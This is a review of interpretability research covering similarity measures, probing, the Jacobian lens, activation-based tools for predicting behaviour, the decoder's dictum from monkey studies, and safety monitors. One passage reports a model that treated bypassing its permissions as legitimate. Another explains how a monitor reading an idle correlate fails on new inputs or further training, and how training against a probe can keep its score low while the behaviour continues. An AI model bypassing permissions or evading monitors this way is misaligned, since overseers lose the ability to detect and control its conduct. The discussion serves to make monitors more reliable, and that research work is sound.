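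where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two sets of activations, Σ_XY holds the covariances between them, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if someone rotates either set or multiplies all of it by one number.

CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most. The next table compares two other networks with the earlier one, which has activation (10a, b) and output a + b. In the table, c is independent of a and b and, like them, has variance 1.

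| Second network's activation | Its output weights | Its output | CKA with (10a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 10b) | 1 and 0.1 | a + b | 0.02 |
| (10a, c) | 0.1 and 1 | a + c | 0.9999 |

The first comparison network computes exactly the same output as the original, but its CKA with the original is close to 0. The second has a CKA of almost 1, but its outputs correlate with the original's at only 0.5.

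In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) produced the first kind of mismatch in real networks. Moving the activations of some inputs a long way in one direction can sharply lower CKA while leaving the classes as easy to separate as before. They also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA between layers while changing the networks' behaviour little. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently.

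Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore those that don't. They varied the random starting weights and deleted principal components from the activations, then checked whether larger measured differences went with larger differences in behaviour. CKA could miss the loss of many low-variance components. An older measure, orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, did surprisingly well, but in some settings every measure failed. They counted a probe's accuracy as one of the behaviours, so part of the test checked whether CKA tracks what can be decoded from a network. Only the other behaviours, such as accuracy on unusual inputs, concerned what the network does.

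### Equally important features that take up unequal space

In the example network, *a* accounts for 99% of the variance and *b* for 1%, although both matter equally to the output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that ordinary training produces such imbalances.

Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones, through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and the networks reported both perfectly on new data. To measure how much of the last hidden layer each feature took up, they did the reverse of what a probe does: they predicted the activations from the feature's value and recorded the share of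 variance explained.

The easy feature took up far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard feature. A plot of the activations along their two main directions of variation showed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. A researcher relying on this plot would probably conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

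Learning order explained part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the networks learned the hard feature first. A hard feature can also be built from intermediate results in several ways, so some variance may go to those results rather than to the feature itself. The gap vanished when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant inputs. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. The researchers found similar biases in image networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture and task weakened or reversed them.

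Variance is a poor guide to importance because it measures only the size of a signal. The signal's effect on the output also depends on the weights applied to it, so a small signal can have a large effect if a later layer gives it a large weight. Methods that favour large signals, such as plots of principal components, CKA and the reconstruction term of an SAE, will tend to favour easy, early and common features. This is consistent with the finding that SAEs recovered mainly the most common directions from artificial activations.

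### Defining a direction by its effect on later words

Researchers can define a feature by its effect on the output instead of scoring it after finding it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which defines a feature this way for every token in a model's vocabulary.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and token alters the final layer at that token and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives these alterations to a first approximation. Anthropic's researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

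J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ and then by the output layer W_U gives a score for each token, up to some rescaling. A high score means the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens's direction for one token. The logit lens leaves out J_ℓ, and its results in earlier layers are often unreadable.

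In the two-number network with activation (s + n, n), the corresponding direction is (1, 1). Pushing the activation along this direction always raises the output. But the activation's dot product with it is s + 2n, the network's output, so a researcher interested in s would still need the probe.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, such as "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five. When the researchers suppressed the lens's directions, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted, which improved its behaviour when nobody interrupted it. Deleting the related directions largely removed the improvement.

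Most of the model's features lie outside the small set of lens directions that are strongly active at any one time. The model still parses and writes when the lens directions are suppressed, so these other features affect its behaviour. The lens can also miss a state that affects behaviour. For example, if a push raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its average effect is zero. The researchers also acknowledge that the basic method covers only single-token concepts and that its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

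### Activation readings compared with the transcript

A second Anthropic project tested whether reading activations helps predict behaviour. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system called CHIVE to find out why models behave unexpectedly. It samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags odd behaviour, such as a coding mistake. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

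The outcomes provide a test for interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, is given the transcript, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictor and various attempts to make the tools more useful.

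The tools sometimes helped, as when one model made an error in a function for generating random numbers and the autoencoder's description, "likely generating a random integer between min and max", correctly pointed to misleading parameter names as the cause. In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their outputs usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

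The Jacobian lens was not among the three tools, and the strongest evidence for it comes from changing activations, which CHIVE's predictors could not do. CHIVE is also about whether changing the prompt would alter the behaviour, whereas the lens concerns changes to an internal state. A predictor could have an accurate reading of a state that the model uses and still fail to predict the effect of changing the prompt.

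Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, whereas Anthropic mainly uses such tools on more sophisticated ones, where nobody can check the answer by editing the prompt. For example, the company's safety reports claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Until the tools do better on questions with checkable answers, Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on the tools' readings as only suggestive.

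## General arguments over whether decodability shows that a feature matters

Much of interpretability relies on the inference that if a probe can decode a property from a network's activations, the network represents and uses that property. This inference is not deductively valid, because a probe can decode a property that the network doesn't use. Its defenders can still argue that decodability is evidence of use, and the dispute is then about how strong that evidence is.

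### Why the deduction fails and what is left of it

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a general counterexample. In it, an activation Z has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ holds an accurate model of whatever produced the input, but the later layers use only Z₂. A probe on Z will find the model, although changing Z₁ cannot alter the output, as with the idle units in the adding network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this could easily happen in practice, because a linear map from a large activation is flexible enough to pick out some simple fact that the network never uses.

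The best argument for treating decodability as evidence that a feature matters is that later layers, like linear probes, begin by taking weighted sums of an activation's numbers. A property that a layer uses is therefore likely to be in a form that a linear probe can read, while an unused property might be in any form, or absent. Linear probes should then score well more often on used properties than on unused ones.

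Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

odds of use after the result = odds before × P(result | used) / P(result | unused).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A high score raises the odds that the network uses the property only if this ratio is above 1. Every row of the table starts with a 20% chance of use, or odds of 1 to 4. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Result | Probability if used | Probability if unused | Ratio | Chance of use afterwards |
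|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores above 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Probe scores below 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Probe far outperforms one on an untrained network | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 50% |
| Swapping the value changes the output as predicted | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 | 83% |

With these numbers, a high score is only weak evidence that the network uses a property, because most unused properties also score high. A low score is more informative. A high score also does little to settle disagreements. Someone who began 80% confident that the property is used would move only to 83%, and would still be 60 points above someone who began at 20% and saw the same score.

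If a property is easy to read from the input, that alone could explain high decoding scores at all 30 layers, so the scores shouldn't be counted as 30 separate pieces of evidence that the network uses the property. Multiplying the odds of use by the first ratio 30 times would raise the probability from 20% to about 98%, but that calculation assumes the scores are independent.

The experiments described earlier suggest that the real ratio for a decoding score alone can be close to 1. Ravichander and colleagues decoded tense about equally well whether or not it could have helped the model, although a model does not always use a property that could help it. In amnesic probing, decoding accuracy was a poor predictor of how much removing a property harmed the model's performance. The ratio is probably higher for a property that takes a lot of computation to extract, such as the board position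 in Othello-GPT, because a network is less likely to represent it by accident. Even so, the network might compute such a property only in the course of computing something else.

### Whether an idle state represents anything

People who agree that a state has no effect can still disagree about whether it is a representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that some machine-learning researchers use that word for any intermediate activation pattern, but the paper reserves it for an "exploitable encoding of information". The idle copy of i + j is hard to classify under that definition, because nothing exploits it, but changing one output weight would let the output use it.

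*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) separates representation from information, which it defines as whatever someone can learn from an object's causal history. Information in this sense is always true, and a rock can carry it as well as a thermometer can. But the thermometer also has the function of representing temperature, so it can misrepresent the temperature.

Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main philosophical conditions on representation. The table applies four of them, and one proposed by Harding, to two idle states: an accidental copy and a state that training shaped with an auxiliary loss.

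| Condition | What a representation needs | Accidental copy | State with its own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The state makes the property certain, or at least more probable | Meets it | Meets it |
| Structure | Relations among states mirror relations among the things represented | Meets it if its values keep the right pattern | Meets it if its values keep the right pattern |
| Causal powers | The state helps to cause the system's behaviour | Fails | Fails |
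| Selection | An evolution-like process gave the state its function | Fails | Arguably meets it |
| Use | The system uses the information to perform its task | Fails | Fails |

Fred Dretske and others hold that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. The idle copy of i + j easily meets this condition. Its structure also matches that of the sums, since larger sums give larger values. But carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that structure alone does not determine which of several similarly structured things a state is about.

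Jerry Fodor required representations to have causal powers, so a state that has no effect doesn't count as one. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet this condition and the other conditions for representation they consider. But editing particular states, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board, can't show that every state a probe can read has an effect.

Harding's use criterion also rules out both states. According to *Representation in large language models*, Harding's 2023 account of representation in language processing requires that the system use the information a state carries to perform the task. It also requires that the state be able to misrepresent, because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper rejects the misrepresentation requirement, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains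 anything by itself, but keeps conditions close to Harding's on information and use.

The answer is least settled when a state's function is judged by what training selected it for. An auxiliary loss directly trains a state to encode a target, so the state seems to have the function of carrying that information even if nothing reads it. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that function also depends on the downstream parts that use a state, and here there are none. The opposite problem arises for a state that was useful early in training but is now idle, as some class-selective units may be.

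Requiring that a network use a state before we say the state represents something also helps with what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state meant to represent dogs also responds to horses in poor light. Judged only by the information it carries, the state could equally represent "dog, or horse in poor light". The probes for kinds of reasoning had the same problem, because the activations also carried information about the format of the question. Looking at what later layers do with a state could help researchers determine what it represents, but only if later layers use it.

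How "representation" is defined does not change the predicted result of any intervention. The definition matters when someone moves from saying that a network represents a property to using that representation to explain the network's behaviour, because a state with no effect on behaviour cannot explain it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target and supports reliable predictions. Those predictions have to come from the model, so an accurate model that the system does not use would not be enough.

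### The decoder's dictum and the silenced monkeys

This argument began in neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to infer from recorded brain activity what a person or animal is seeing or deciding. The philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that successfully decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, partly because a classifier may use information that the rest of the brain does not.

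Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, studied macaques that judged which way a pattern was moving. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fired as though they were accumulating evidence for a decision, and their activity correlated strongly with the animals' choices. Yet silencing LIP had no measurable effect on those choices. Silencing the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, did impair them, so the procedure could affect choices.

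One explanation is that the decision forms elsewhere and LIP then receives a signal about it. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that such top-down signals may produce the correlations between neurons and choices that researchers often take as signs of a causal contribution. A later study, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, tries to separate the causal part by measuring the correlations before and after inactivation. In a standard transformer, later layers cannot send signals back to earlier ones while processing the same token. But once a model has written part of its answer, a probe on the activations for the following tokens may detect a choice the model has already made.

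The other explanation is that LIP does contribute but the brain compensates for its loss. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, tested this in four monkeys. They silenced cortex in one hemisphere, about 1.5 times the volume silenced in the earlier studies, and tracked the monkeys' choices trial by trial. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

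In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear early bias, they were initially right on about 60% of trials when that side was correct and 80% to 100% when the other side was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by the 500th, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the silencing drug directly, the bias also weakened from one session to the next. An experimenter who averaged over whole sessions, or looked only at later ones, could easily have missed the bias.

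Jeurissen and colleagues therefore conclude that a negative result does not rule out a causal role. They also suggest that the moving elements in the Katz experiment were so conspicuous that the monkeys may not have needed to accumulate evidence, in which case LIP would have contributed little.

However, their result does not show that the dictum is right. Silencing LIP consistently biased the animals towards one side, but its effect on their sensitivity to the evidence varied from animal to animal. This is good evidence that LIP affects choices, but weaker support for the claim that choices depend on the accumulated evidence that researchers can decode there. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and represents the evidence for both options, which might have hidden a loss of sensitivity.

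The comparison with neural networks is also limited, because a network with frozen weights cannot learn to compensate for a deleted state over hundreds of trials. The experimenter only has to account for later layers that compensate immediately. Retraining the network after the deletion makes slower compensation possible again.

### A gauge need not drive what it measures

A decodable state can be useful even if it has no effect on behaviour, just as a fuel gauge is useful although its needle does nothing for the engine. A probe that flags harmful behaviour needs a state that reliably accompanies the behaviour, whether or not the state causes it. Developers can act on the warning by withholding an answer or passing the question to another system. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count such decisions among the practical uses of methods that detect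 errors from internal states.

This argument is sound but incomplete. Requiring proof that the network uses a feature would rule out good monitors for no reason. But a monitor has to keep working after the tests are over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) distinguishes describing a system from predicting its behaviour on new kinds of input and from controlling it. A monitor doesn't need to support control, but it does need to support prediction, and a correlation in the test data does not guarantee that.

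The reply to the monitoring argument is that an idle correlate may fail to predict the behaviour on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a network receives whole numbers x from 1 to 10 and outputs 2x, and an output above 10 is dangerous. An idle unit equals 1 when x is at least 6 and 0 otherwise, so it identifies every dangerous output without error. If the network then receives 5.5, the output is 11 but the unit is still 0. If further training changes the output to 4x, every whole number from 3 upwards produces a dangerous output, and the unit misses three of the eight cases. The loss on the output does not correct the unit, because the unit's output weight is zero. Training a model to keep a probe's score low could also hold the unit at 0 without changing the behaviour.

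A monitor can be unreliable even if it reads a feature that the model uses. In the network that outputs the larger of a and b, a monitor might read a, which often determines the output. An input that activates only b would then produce the behaviour while the monitor read 0. Conversely, a monitor could safely read a feature that has no effect on the behaviour, if that feature recorded something the behaviour could not occur without. For a monitor to be reliable, the behaviour must seldom occur while the reading is low, both on the inputs the model will actually receive and after any further training it undergoes.

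Researchers can test how reliably a given monitor detects a behaviour. They can collect examples of the behaviour that lack its usual signs in the text, since some probes failed when those signs were missing. They can also search for prompts that produce the behaviour with a low score. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent cases, its miss rate on cases of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to other kinds of cases, so the deliberate search matters more than a larger sample of the same examples. Researchers need to repeat the tests after each round of further training.

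A monitor doesn't have to read a state that the network uses, but an intervention can still help test it. If researchers know what causes the behaviour, they can change that cause and check whether the monitor's score changes with the behaviour. If the monitor reads only a side effect, its score will sometimes stay the same when the behaviour changes.

Monitors that read activations are also worth comparing with a text-only classifier, because if the classifier does as well, including on new inputs, reading the activations has gained nothing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how skipping this comparison can mislead. It re-examined experiments in which language models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Earlier work had taken this as a sign that the models monitor their internal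 states, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. When Singh and colleagues relabelled the examples so that the meaning of the task no longer helped, the models fell closer to chance. A label computed from a model's internal state can therefore be easy to predict from the input alone.

### Comparing a result with a random network

The proposal from Méloux and colleagues takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

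The equivalent precaution for neural networks is to run the whole analysis on networks that cannot have learned anything. Let T be the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher resets the weights to random values B times and counts how many of the random networks score at least T. The p-value, which measures how surprising T would be if the trained network were no different from a random one, is

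p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 30 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 31/101, or about 0.31. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 random networks, p is just below 0.05 if none match.

Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with 100 random networks, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. The other layers may still carry information about parts of speech, since much of it is already available in the vectors for individual words. The sentiment result also does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the sample was small and BERT's advantage over the random networks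 grew in the later layers.

The main objection is that a feature can be more decodable from a trained network than from random ones without the trained network using it. For example, a state trained with its own auxiliary loss could pass this test and have no effect on behaviour. A network might also rely heavily on a property that random networks preserve equally well, such as which word it has just read. Méloux and colleagues call the correction of such false positives "a low bar". They also want researchers to state which question an explanation answers, report their uncertainty, and check whether an incompatible explanation fits the same evidence. Causal experiments need that last check too, because two incompatible accounts of a network can both score highly on interchange interventions.

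### Building intervention into the definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take a different approach and put use into the definition of a causal world model. In their scheme, a network turns data into a state Z and then turns Z into an output. Z contains a world model M if a simple function g, usually linear, maps Z to M, and M is itself a simple summary of the world that produced the data. They then add three further conditions:

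- The model is **learned** if no equally simple function could extract M from the raw data.
- It is **emergent** if no equally simple function could extract M from the output, since otherwise the task itself would nearly force the network to have it.
- It is **causal** if M determines some varying aspect of the output, such as whether a generated review is positive.

The requirement that the model be learned is hard to meet, because the data may already contain the model. Counts of how often words occur together, for example, contain rough linear models of gender and geography. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough run of readings from a single instrument contains a complete copy of the changing state of a system with several hidden variables. For a system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings are enough. A network trained to predict the next reading might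 therefore seem to have discovered the hidden variables when they were already in its input.

The causal condition only works if researchers test it on altered states. If the adding network only receives inputs with k = 0, its first unit, i + j, equals the output on every input, so this idle unit seems to determine the output. Setting the unit to zero leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the unit does not determine it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend testing the condition on states that no ordinary input produces.

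That recommendation is also the definition's weak point. As the dispute over patching showed, unnatural states can activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary use, so a model might pass the test only because of those pathways. It might also wrongly fail if the network holds a second copy of M, because changing one copy may leave the output the same. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow approximate matches and models that apply only in some contexts. This makes the definition more realistic, but researchers must again decide how large an effect has to be before it counts.

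### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research partly by whether its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They score a proposal on how precisely it specifies the action and on how well researchers have tested the result. A method for changing a model's behaviour should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across models and settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact. An explanation meant for doctors should improve their decisions.

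This standard is easier for idle states to meet than the causal definition. A probe on an idle state could pass if it caught errors that simpler methods missed, while a steering direction with a real but tiny effect would probably fail. The standard therefore suits the monitoring argument, as long as the tests include the new inputs and further training that could break the correlation.

David Bau objects that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful, so curiosity-driven research deserves support for its own sake. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, and say they want a standard for judging the field rather than an immediate application from every paper.

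Méloux and colleagues object, more damagingly, that a test of usefulness can produce false positives like any other test. In the study of missed medical hazards, for example, weak pushes corrected a few misses. This might have looked like a small practical success if the researchers had not found that a random push did about as well.
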